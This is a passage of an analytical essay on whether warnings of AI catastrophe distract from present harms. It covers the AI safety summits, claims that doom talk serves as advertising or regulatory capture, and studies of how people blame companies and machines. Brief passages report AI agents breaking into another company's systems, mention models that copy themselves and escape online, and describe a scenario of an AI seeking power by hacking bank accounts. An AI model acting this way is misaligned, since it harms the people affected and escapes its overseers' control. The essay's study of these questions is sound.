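The British summit is the critics' strongest example, because the government openly chose its guests to fit its subject. In an introduction to the event, the UK government limited the scope to frontier AI and a few dangerous specialised systems. It named two main categories of risk, which were misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. It planned a small meeting with guests from government, business, research and civil society who had "already done thinking in this area". This is close to what the critics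 describe, since someone who had spent ten years helping workers challenge automated dismissals would not obviously qualify.

When formal preparations for the AI Safety Summit began in September, the prime minister's two representatives opened discussions with governments and leading frontier AI organisations. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, held a separate roundtable for civil society groups. One of the representatives, the technology investor Matt Clifford, said in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) that places would be divided roughly between ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society.

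On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Rishi Sunak. Its coordinators were Connected by Data, which campaigns for public influence over data and AI; the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions; and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights. Amnesty International, Liberty and the AI Now Institute signed, as did union federations from the United States and Europe. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* identified Tabitha Goldstaub and Neil Lawrence among the signatories. Each had chaired one of the two advisory groups that the government disbanded that year.

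Cantwell-Corn reproduced most of the text in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*. The signatories mainly complained that the government had "marginalised" the communities and workers most affected by AI, and that the summit was too concerned with "remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by the same corporations that wanted to shape the rules. Their examples of present harm were dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling for loans, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing. They asked for people exposed to such harms to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in the work that followed.

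The signatories wrote that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". They were not asking Sunak to ignore those risks, so the main disagreement was about the order of work. Their claim is plausible for some kinds of work. A regulator that has learned to inspect a hiring tool and demand records from its maker will have staff and legal powers it can use on a more dangerous system. The claim is less plausible for preventing AI from helping someone make a biological weapon, because that needs different experts and tests, and the signatories did not explain how work on present harms would help with it.

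The official list includes no unions, which supports the letter's complaint about their exclusion. The complaint about civil society is weaker. Academic and civil society bodies outnumbered industry by 46 to 40, and they included AI Now, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, and Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League. AI Now and Mozilla were on the guest list even though they had signed the letter. Kate Bell of the TUC said that it "shouldn't just be tech bros and politicians" who decide the future of AI, but the summit at Bletchley included a wider range of people than this suggests.

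The figure of 46 still overstates how many people came to speak about documented harms. More than a dozen of the 46 were universities, and others, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, were concerned mainly with extreme risks. ARTICLE 19, which defends freedom of expression and had signed the letter, called the guest list "far from inclusive" as the summit opened. Of the 40 industry bodies, 34 were technology companies and half had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

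### The agenda and the reason for it

The UK government's summit programme, published in mid-October, scheduled four roundtables on risk for the first day. Three were on misuse of frontier AI, unpredictable leaps in its capability and loss of control over it. The fourth, on frontier AI's effects on society, had to cover election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. On the second day Sunak met a smaller group of governments, companies and experts.

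Ministers, officials, academics and heads of non-profits, rather than company representatives, chaired the eight roundtables on the first day, according to the notes in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Four roundtables covered risks and four covered what to do about them. Marietje Schaake of Stanford, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on society. Her group concluded that frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality", and wanted governments to apply existing rules on privacy and liability and to put citizens on advisory boards. The loss-of-control group was more cautious, concluding that current models posed no existential risk and that nobody knew whether people could ever build a system able to escape human control, though the evidence did not rule it out.

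The summit therefore discussed bias and inequality, but gave them less weight than other risks. In his closing statement as chair, Sunak recorded substantial discussion of AI's wider effects on society, but said participants had recognised misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as "particularly pressing", according to the UK government. The summit's main product was the Bletchley Declaration, which a minister told UK Parliament 28 governments had signed.

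Before anyone wrote to Sunak, the organisers had explained why the summit would focus on frontier AI. They said they did not want to minimise misinformation, discrimination or mass automation, but that international bodies including the OECD and the Council of Europe were already dealing with these, and that countries could also address them at home. They argued that a summit on frontier AI would add something new instead of repeating that work. Sunak said that people did not need to lose sleep over existential risk "right now", but that the consequences would be extremely serious if it materialised.

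Dividing the work this way is reasonable in principle, and a meeting of 100 people has to leave something out. But the defence depends on whether the other processes worked. The British government pointed to its plan to have existing regulators oversee AI, but the regulator responsible for discrimination could not afford the specialists it needed to do this.

### Whether the subject caused the imbalance

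Powerful companies were prominent in technology policy long before the open letters, including in discussions that were not about extinction. In April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg was the only witness at a joint hearing of two Senate committees on Facebook's misuse of personal data. That year the European Commission appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, later complained that only four were ethicists and that industry had the strongest presence.

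When a committee defines its subject as harm to people's rights, it can choose different witnesses. The House oversight committee's May 2019 hearing on face recognition and civil rights had five: Buolamwini, two legal scholars, a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union and a former police chief. None came from a company. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested, testified at a House hearing on face recognition in July 2021.

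These examples suggest that the subject matters, but the organiser's purpose matters at least as much. The 2018 Senate committees called Zuckerberg to answer for what his company had done, while some senators in May 2023 wanted Altman's advice. Counting company witnesses misses this difference, and a few well-known hearings are not a fair sample. Better evidence would be the witness lists of every AI hearing held by the same committees from about 2018 to 2026, sorted by subject and by whether lawmakers called each witness to advise or to answer for something. Researchers could then see whether company witnesses called to advise became more common after spring 2023, and whether this happened only at hearings on extreme risks.

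A lost seat counts as distraction only if the person would have been heard at some other event had there been no warnings of catastrophe. Without those warnings, Sunak might have held no AI summit at all, so the Algorithmic Justice League would not have had a seat there either. The case for distraction is stronger in the Senate, where Schumer would probably have organised something on AI after ChatGPT anyway. But most of his forums covered subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

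### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, which followed Bletchley, the hosts added innovation and inclusion to the safety agenda. Sixteen companies promised to publish how they would measure severe risks from their most capable models, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep those risks below a limit. These commitments were voluntary and concerned extreme dangers, not bias or surveillance.

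The French government went much further in February 2025, renaming the meeting the AI Action Summit and giving it five themes, including AI in the public interest and the future of work. More than 1,000 people came from over 100 countries, about ten times as many as the British had planned for. Some 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused, and JD Vance, the American vice-president, told delegates he had not come to talk about safety. India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was larger again, with a public exhibition and a programme on people, the planet and progress. More than 80 countries, including the United States, endorsed its declaration, but its measures were voluntary.

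A wider agenda brought in more people, as the signatories of the letter to Sunak had hoped, but it did not lead to binding commitments on the harms they had listed. The most specific promises of the whole series were those companies made at Seoul about extreme risks. It would be unfair to blame the wider agenda for this, because Donald Trump had returned to office by the time of the Paris summit, and both France and India also used their summits to attract investment. But governments still did not agree on firm rules against biased or intrusive AI when the organisers gave talk of extinction much less room, which makes it hard to argue that such talk was the main thing stopping them at Bletchley.

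## Whether warnings of catastrophe work as advertising and as a route to favourable rules

Company executives held many of the seats at the hearings and summits of 2023, whether or not extinction was the subject. Critics also argue that the warnings themselves benefit these executives by giving their companies free advertising and helping them win favourable rules. Neither benefit is a distraction unless it also reduces action on documented harms.

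### How danger might sell a product

Margaret Mitchell, one of the four researchers who answered the pause letter, thinks AI is less powerful than many people claim. According to Time's *Margaret Mitchell*, she also holds that talk of it ending the world perversely helps the companies that promote it. The clearest account of how this might work came three years later from Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, joked that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. Spelled out, the route has four steps:

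1. People who build AI say that it could kill everyone.
2. Customers and investors conclude that it must be extraordinarily powerful.
3. They expect something that powerful to do ordinary work well.
4. Customers adopt it, and investors pay more for a share in its makers.

Gebru linked the advertising argument to documented harms. In remarks quoted in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that technology leaders market their systems as all-knowing and superintelligent "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems". A hospital that believes it is buying a near-superintelligent system may not check whether the software ranks its Black patients correctly.

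The second step has some support. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. But the third step is doubtful, because someone who warns about losing control of AI implies both that it is powerful and that it doesn't reliably do what people tell it. A firm that wants software to answer its customers has good reason to worry about that unreliability.

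Serazio's own research also counts against the idea that danger appeals to customers. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In those he describes, AI organises book clubs, writes children's fan letters and helps with eulogies. If fear sold AI to the public, advertisers would presumably use it. He also calls AI "deeply unpopular".

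Investors are a more plausible audience for the warnings. A venture capital fund can lose money on most of its companies if one grows enormously, so it may care more about how powerful the technology could become than about how well it works now. Serazio argues that companies seeking the highest valuations in history have to be selling the most powerful technology in history. On his account, the warnings are part of the sale, "intentional or not", and the risks may also be real.

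### ChatGPT and the investment boom

Swoboda and colleagues thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for the investment boom than talk of extinction, and the order of events supports them. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, two months before the pause letter. By 22 May, eight days before the extinction statement, Gebru was comparing AI to a gold rush (Pringle, 2023, *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a ‘gold rush’*).

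Over a longer period, the warnings look more important. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn of extinction, had perhaps done more than anyone to speed up the development of human-level AI. He credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind find funding when few people took the goal seriously, and with influencing the decision to start OpenAI. In a reply to Akash under *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter complained that the front-runners in the race were all "AI Safety companies", and also thought ChatGPT had drawn in billions from people who would otherwise never have looked at AI. Warnings seem to have helped some of these companies get started, and a working product then attracted much larger sums.

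Gary Marcus, the psychologist who testified beside Altman in May 2023, wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that venture capitalists invest billions more whenever "Doomers" raise the alarm, and that a decade of such talk has made the leading companies richer and more powerful. He gave no figures that would separate the effect of the warnings from that of the technology. New capabilities tend to prompt both warnings and investment. The pause letter, for instance, closely followed GPT-4, which would have excited investors anyway.

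One way to test whether warnings of extinction add to a company's value is to compare companies whose leaders give them with companies whose leaders don't. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried about extinction, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Meta, whose leaders did not sign the extinction statement, also kept spending heavily on AI. A few examples can't show that warnings add nothing to a company's value, but they do show that investors don't insist on them.

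### Altman's licences

The second route depends on officials. In the version that critics discussed most in 2023, it runs as follows:

1. Warnings persuade legislators that only approved companies should build the most capable systems.
2. Legislators turn to the leading companies for help in writing the conditions.
3. Meeting the conditions costs roughly the same whatever the size of the company.
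4. The leading companies can afford this and their potential rivals can't.

Altman's testimony to the Senate on 16 May 2023 fits the first two steps. He proposed a new agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. The agency would write safety standards and test models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and escaping onto the internet. Independent experts would check whether each model met the standards.

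Whether such a scheme would protect OpenAI depends on the threshold. Suppose that tests, audits and lawyers cost every licensed company $20 million a year. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $40 million. But if the start-up's models fall below the threshold, it pays nothing, and the cost falls on OpenAI and its closest competitors. Altman told the senators that he did not want to slow down small companies or open-source projects. Even a high threshold could discourage a growing company from crossing it, and OpenAI, which proposed the scheme, would have a strong interest in where officials set the threshold.

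Marcus supported a new agency but warned at the same hearing that rules could become a kind of greenwashing that did little except keep out small players. Nobody can check whether Altman's licensing proposal would have had that effect, because Congress has never passed a licensing law. If the warnings of catastrophe were meant to secure one, they have not worked so far.

Meredith Whittaker said she would believe the executives who signed the extinction statement when they quit their jobs. A chief executive who asks the Senate for rules while continuing to train larger models invites suspicion. The usual defence is that if one company stops alone, it leaves the work to less careful competitors, which is why the pause letter asked all of them to stop together. This is coherent, but an executive who cared only about profit could say the same.

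### What OpenAI asked for in Europe

*AIs and alignment with human values* mentions that OpenAI lobbied for less regulation while publicly calling for more. In June 2023 Time magazine published details of the company's lobbying in Brussels, using documents from freedom of information requests. The European Union's draft AI Act placed heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps to decide whom to hire, and some legislators wanted to treat general-purpose models as high-risk too. In September 2022 OpenAI argued in a paper sent to officials that GPT-3, then its best-known language model, was not itself high-risk, although people could put it to high-risk uses. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not class general-purpose models as high-risk, and it gave their makers a shorter list of duties.

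Altman's critics saw this as hypocrisy. The two positions are consistent if one wants strict rules for future systems and light rules for those already on sale, and Altman said much the same in Washington. But the critics object to this arrangement because documented harms come from systems already in use.

The lobbying is good evidence that OpenAI resisted rules on its existing products, but poor evidence that warnings of extinction helped it do so. The company wrote its paper before ChatGPT came out and months before either open letter, and it told officials that its product was fairly safe. Technology companies have long lobbied in this way, and it seems to have worked without warnings of extinction.

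### The charge returns in autumn 2026

People made both claims again in September 2026. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken into another company's systems. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed and put the risk above 10 percent within ten years. On 12 September Amodei, the company's chief executive, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down together.

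Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, at valuations that might reach a trillion dollars or more. This made it easier than in 2023 to believe that the warnings were a sales pitch. Natasha Lennard (2026) made that charge in her Intercept article *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. She wrote that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption means asking people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get very rich. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, called the executives' talk a "misdirection play". A Wired headline on an interview with Gebru quoted her as saying the talk of doom is "meant to distract us".

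In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), an interview with the journalist Gil Durán, Gebru took the executives' coded message to be that there will be a utopia if "the good guys" control the machine god and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She connected the rising rhetoric to the companies' planned share sales and to the defence contracts they want. She then said the companies were also using the rhetoric "as an excuse not to IPO", meaning not to sell shares to the public.

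These two suggestions imply opposite behaviour. If warnings raise share prices, companies should want to sell shares when the warnings are loudest. Companies that use warnings as an excuse to delay a sale would instead be hiding some other weakness. Either could be true of a particular company, but a theory that predicts both a sale and a delay is hard to test. The excuse fits Anthropic badly, since it had filed papers for a share sale the week before the interview came out, according to *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

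It fits OpenAI better, because the company had postponed its sale to 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?*, suggested that both companies' valuations had become harder to justify because cheap Chinese models had started a price war, a court had ruled against the use of copyrighted material in training, and poorly controlled agents had become a legal liability. The point about agents is in tension with his claim a month earlier that talk of doom brings in billions. Both could be true if investors see a machine that might take over the world in 2030 as valuable, but see one that broke into another company's computers in July as a legal risk.

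Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, proposed a different motive. Anthropic and OpenAI, they argued, were spending money too fast. Each company has to keep buying computing power because its competitors do, so an agreement to slow down would let all of them save money without any of them falling behind. This explains a call for slower progress better than the advertising theory does, because a company that wants to impress investors with its growth would be unlikely to ask to grow more slowly. Wimbish and Dayen also asked why legislators should panic when they could use existing laws.

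In a second version of the regulatory capture claim, Gebru accused the companies of lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody would hold them liable under existing law. The computer scientist Talia Ringer made a related charge in *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* (2026), arguing that executives were using fear to get the rules that suited them. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed voluntary safety standards (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). The signatories included Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. This was good evidence for critics who expected warnings to end in self-regulation, because seventeen days after his essay, Amodei's company had agreed to standards that nobody could enforce.

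But self-regulation and licensing are nearly opposite outcomes, since licences must be binding to keep rivals out, while voluntary standards are a way to avoid binding rules. Critics have called both "regulatory capture", and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, used the same phrase for Amodei's November request for binding legislation. If every policy a company supports counts as capture, the term is no use for choosing between policies. Critics need to say which rule they mean and whom it would help.

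### Critics who grant that the warnings are sincere

Several critics were more willing in 2026 than in 2023 to accept that the warnings were honest. David Karpf, who studies political communication, wrote that this "isn't just marketing hype" and that the people in the laboratories believe what they say. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, added that their belief is no reason for anyone else to share it. Marcus also saw good reason to believe that people at these companies are really afraid. He doubted only that their technical skill gave them much insight into how a machine could kill every human being.

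In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) took Coxon and Hubinger to be acting in good faith, but wrote that alarmism might still become a kind of salesmanship. He cited Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and thinks existential claims may create a smokescreen, intended or not, for fraud, deepfakes and other present dangers. In a later essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball suggested that a sales story could also be a sincere belief. He argued that technology companies had promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions lie beyond ordinary understanding, and had done it so well that they now seemed to believe it.

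Bender and Hanna called the warnings a "maneuver" in 2023, but Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, wrote that a subculture within the industry "fervently believes" it is building a machine god. They still called the story Big Tech's narrative. They also quoted a passage from Bender and Hanna's book that describes people who fear AI and people who promote it as two sides of one coin, since both think its development is inevitable and its products will be autonomous and powerful.

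### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, an essayist who has long written about AI risk, answered the harsher version of the charge in October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He considered three explanations for why companies warn of extinction: to promote their products, to distract from near-term harms, and to get rules that shut out competitors. He called all of them "clearly false" and gave three reasons.

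His first point was that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. About 72 percent wanted AI safety research to get higher priority. Hinton and Bengio began warning the public in 2023, while LeCun, the only one of the three who runs an AI company, is not worried. If the warnings were a way to make money, one would expect LeCun to be giving them and the other two not to be.

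Others gave up money to issue a warning. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions as well. Both passed the test that Whittaker had set in 2023.

The survey is strong evidence that the fear did not start as company publicity and that it is common outside the companies. It is weaker evidence that outsiders are just as concerned as insiders, because the figures Alexander gives don't separate academics from respondents in industry. Academics can also gain when their field seems important, though much less than a founder can. Hinton had worked at Google for a decade, so he was independent only after he resigned. A resignation shows that the person who left was sincere, but it doesn't show that the executives who stayed are.

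For the executives, Alexander relied on his second reason, that they were worried before they had companies to promote. A 62-page record shows Amodei debating AI safety strategy with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he did not work in technology. In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, he worried about an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could learn to cooperate. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI might build a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

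This history makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fear for the share sale, or that the idea of a joint slowdown was new to him in 2026. Altman also wrote in February 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In her interview with Durán, Gebru recalled asking Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI instead of climate change, and he answered that only AI could kill every single human. She took the long history as a sign that billionaires have always talked like this, but it also means that they gave these warnings before they had chatbots to sell.

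Alexander's third reason was that such plots would be "incredibly dumb", and there is a good case for this. A company that tells the public its product may kill them risks stricter laws, as Swoboda and colleagues had pointed out. It also invites lawsuits and gives its critics a statement to quote in court. But a company might still adopt a foolish plan, and executives may misjudge how the public will react. The argument is also stronger against a scheme to frighten everyone than against a narrower one, such as an executive stressing future dangers to a friendly senator to avoid discussing copyright.

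### Motive and effect

Alexander's evidence is mostly about motive, and it is convincing against the claim that companies made up the danger. It does not address Serazio's claim that warnings sell AI whether or not anyone means them to, or Marcus's claim that sincere people have enriched the companies they fear. Alexander summarised the distraction charge as a claim that every inch of newspaper space about extinction leaves an inch less for plagiarism or water use. He answered it by showing that the people who warn are honest, but their honesty does not reduce the space their warnings take up.

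The economist Bruce Yandle described how sincere campaigners and profiteers can want the same law. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans increased their own Sunday sales. The bootleggers profited whether or not the Baptists were sincere. AI complicates the story because a founder like Amodei may be both a sincere campaigner and someone who profits from the rules.

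Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a similar point about Alexander's own views. The two disagreed over whether worried employees should quit their companies at once and explain their fears publicly, roughly as Whittaker had asked. Alexander opposed this as a general rule. He wanted to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies build powerful AI as fast as they can and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin compared this plan with a technology entrepreneur's openly domineering call for American supremacy. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he wrote that the two differ greatly in tone but "functionally" amount to the same thing, since in both the good guys race ahead because powerful AI is dangerous in other hands. Gebru had heard the same message in the executives' warnings, but Buterin admires Alexander, and his objection did not depend on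 suspecting anyone's motives.

The opposite mistake is to treat a motive as evidence against the warning. A company that sells fire doors has an interest in warning people about fires, and the risk of fire is still real. If Amodei's essay raised the price of Anthropic's shares, the danger would be no smaller, but readers would have a reason to look for other sources on it, such as the academics in Grace and colleagues' survey.

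There is still little evidence of what effects these warnings have. To test whether they work as advertising, researchers could show a warning to some corporate buyers or fund managers and not to others, then ask both groups what they would pay. Once a company's shares trade publicly, researchers could also track how the price moves after an alarming statement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, gave 19 November as the day Anthropic's shares would go on sale. Researchers would need to exclude statements that coincided with a new model or an accident, because those events would move the price anyway.

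Evidence about rules is also thin. In Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), Matthew Petti argued that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer companies. A 2025 article in the journal AI & Society, summarised by Longterm Wiki, argued that safety rules are especially open to capture by powerful companies. These predictions are reasonable, but confirming them would require finding a rule that officials adopted because of the warnings and showing that it helped the leading companies at the expense of others.

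Even a rule like that might have no effect on documented harms. A licence for frontier models could protect OpenAI from competitors without changing how laws against biased hiring are enforced. Self-regulation is more likely to do damage, because companies would gain from it by avoiding enforcement. A critic could prove this by finding a case in which an agency dropped or delayed an action under existing law because companies had promised to police themselves. The critic could look at the agencies that enforce consumer and civil rights law, starting with their decisions after 29 September 2026.

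## Whether blame moves from companies to machines

Warnings of catastrophe might also benefit a company if they lead people to blame its machines for what the company does. In stories about AI "minds" that escape human control, the main character is a machine. Critics fear that people used to such stories will see a wrongful arrest or bad medical advice as the machine's doing, and will ask less about the company that built it or the police force that bought it.

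Warnings of AI catastrophe can shift blame from companies to machines only if they make people see AI as an agent, and if people who see it that way hold companies less responsible. Researchers have tested the second step much more than the first.

### Where the claim comes from

The idea is older than the pause letter. In 2017 Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, and Mario Verdicchio, a computer scientist, proposed describing an AI system as including the humans involved as well as the software, according to a summary in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026). They also warned that debates about AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with that of people. A program is autonomous in that it runs without anyone approving each step, whereas a person's autonomy includes choosing what to aim for and answering for the choice. Someone who confuses the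 two may think the program can also answer for its results.

The 2021 paper *Stochastic Parrots* started from the observation that readers assume fluent text expresses what somebody means, and that this person is accountable for it. A language model produces fluent text without any such person behind it. This was the basis of the authors' later complaint that the pause letter's talk of "powerful digital minds", as quoted by Fox Business, shifts responsibility from builders to machines.

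The letter shifted blame from companies to machines less than its critics implied. A few lines after asking about nonhuman minds, the signatories wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", which puts the responsibility on executives. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduced the text.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that the everyday phrase "the AI decided" leaves out whoever designed, bought, configured and deployed the system. They make a similar complaint about "algorithmic bias", a favourite term of AI ethics researchers, because it can obscure the human choices that produced the bias. They say researchers still need to find out whether humanlike language helps distract people from present harms.

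### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Over more than a decade, the Dutch Tax Administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded repayments that often came to tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a risk model to score applications for the benefit. The model learned from past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but nobody told them why a score was high.

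| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Recover a whole year's benefit over a small mistake | The Tax Administration, under a strict law that parliament had passed and with the approval of the highest administrative court until 2019 |
| Score applications with a risk model | Managers at the Tax Administration |
| Use citizenship as an indicator | The people who designed the model and the managers who accepted it |
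| Stop payments and demand money back | Officials who reviewed files, and fraud teams that cut off all the clients of a suspected childminding agency at once |
| Carry on despite complaints | Senior officials, who in 2017 received a critical report from the National Ombudsman and a warning from one of their own lawyers |

The explanation that "the algorithm did it" leaves out almost all of this. It may still include the citizenship indicator as a fault in the software, but it omits the people who chose that indicator, as well as the managers, the fraud teams, the judges and the officials who ignored the warnings.

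The short version is also wrong about the cause. Many families lost their benefit because investigators suspected their childminding agency, whatever the model's score. The repayment rule then turned small errors into ruinous debts. A perfectly fair model would have changed neither, so a reformer who believed the short version would have fixed the software and left much of the injustice in place.

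The Dutch did not accept that version. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned the following month. In 2021 the data protection authority fined the Tax Administration €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality data. The scandal shows what a careless description can hide, but the blame did not end up with a machine, and warnings of extinction played no part in what happened.

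### Experiments on humanlike descriptions

In 2018 Christie's sold an AI-generated portrait for $432,500 and advertised it as the creation of an algorithm. The money went to the art collective that had selected and printed the picture. Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old whose code the collective had apparently reused, got nothing. The sale prompted Epstein, Levine and colleagues to test how descriptions of AI affect credit and blame in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020). They gave about 320 people a story about a similar artwork. Half read that a human artist had used the AI as a tool, and the other half that the AI was itself an artist.

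Participants who read about an AI artist gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. The same pattern appeared when they divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the humans. The humanlike description therefore reduced the artist's responsibility but increased the technologist's, whereas critics of the pause letter would expect it to reduce the responsibility of those who build AI. The roles don't exactly match those at an AI company, however, because the artist in the story had also trained the model, which at OpenAI would be the developer's job. Epstein and colleagues also acknowledge that their two stories differed in what the AI did as well as in how they described it.

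In later experiments, participants were asked directly about companies. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) used stories based on real incidents and gave the AI a name and hobbies in one version. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) changed only the grammar. Students read about a chatbot called Dr. A.I. that recommended a dangerous cold remedy. One version said the chatbot "made an error when it recommended" the remedy, while the other made the recommendation the subject of the sentence and said the chatbot had generated it. The table shows the average responsibility that participants gave the company.

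| Story | Participants | Measure | Plain version | Humanlike version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair vaccine queue or censored news | 163 | Rating from 1 to 7 | 5.63 | 6.04 |
| Violent cartoon shown to a small child | 101 | Share of 100 percent | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| Dangerous cold remedy | 122 | Rating from 1 to 100 | 69.3 | 72.1 |

The company's responsibility fell only in the cartoon story, where the shares had to add up to 100 percent, so any share given to the machine had to come from someone else. When participants could rate everyone freely, they blamed a humanlike AI more and the company no less. The fall in the cartoon story was barely statistically significant, on a test that looked for a change in only one direction. Some of the responsibility the company lost went to people who worked on the AI. The combined share of the company, its AI team and the programmer fell from 83.0 to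 78.7 percent.

Petersen and Almor nevertheless concluded that describing AI as an agent reduces the blame placed on companies. After adjusting for participants' experience with AI, they found that participants held the company less responsible in the humanlike version (P = 0.036). This is weak evidence, because the unadjusted averages went slightly the other way. Both versions also mentioned that families were about to sue the company, which may have prompted participants to blame it in either version.

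### What mock jurors did with the machine's share

Unlike public anger, damages in court have a fixed total. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a leaked manuscript and the deletion of a firm's data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. Then they learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and they divided the fault again without the AI.

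About 36 percent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One of them used the reasoning that the critics worry about, giving the AI 65 percent of the fault for deleting the data and the company none because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

One participant began by assigning 10 percent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. If the company must answer for its machine, its share should rise to 55 percent. Instead, the participant ended with 25 percent for the victim, 30 for the company and 45 for the user, leaving none for the AI. In a state that simply deducts the victim's share, that change would reduce the victim's award on a $100,000 loss from $90,000 to $75,000.

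In 71 of the 97 sets of answers in which jurors had blamed the AI (73 percent), they moved at least part of its share to the victim or the user once the AI was removed as an option. That count includes jurors who had only scaled up everyone else's original share to bring the total back to 100. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for such scaling, the figure was 27 percent. Some of the remaining change may be inconsistency in the jurors' answers, because no group divided the fault twice with the AI as an option both times.

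The results fit the critics' worry that blame moves from companies to machines better than they fit the critics' explanation of how this happens. Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the stories. The correlations were about 0.1 and not clearly different from zero.

### Stories and warnings about dangerous AI

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied a scenario closer to those in the warnings. In one of their stories, an AI system decided by itself to seek power and hacked bank accounts to pay for it. Participants rated the AI's blame at 73 out of 100 and its user's at 49. When the user had ordered the hacking, the ratings were 47 for the AI and 87 for the user.

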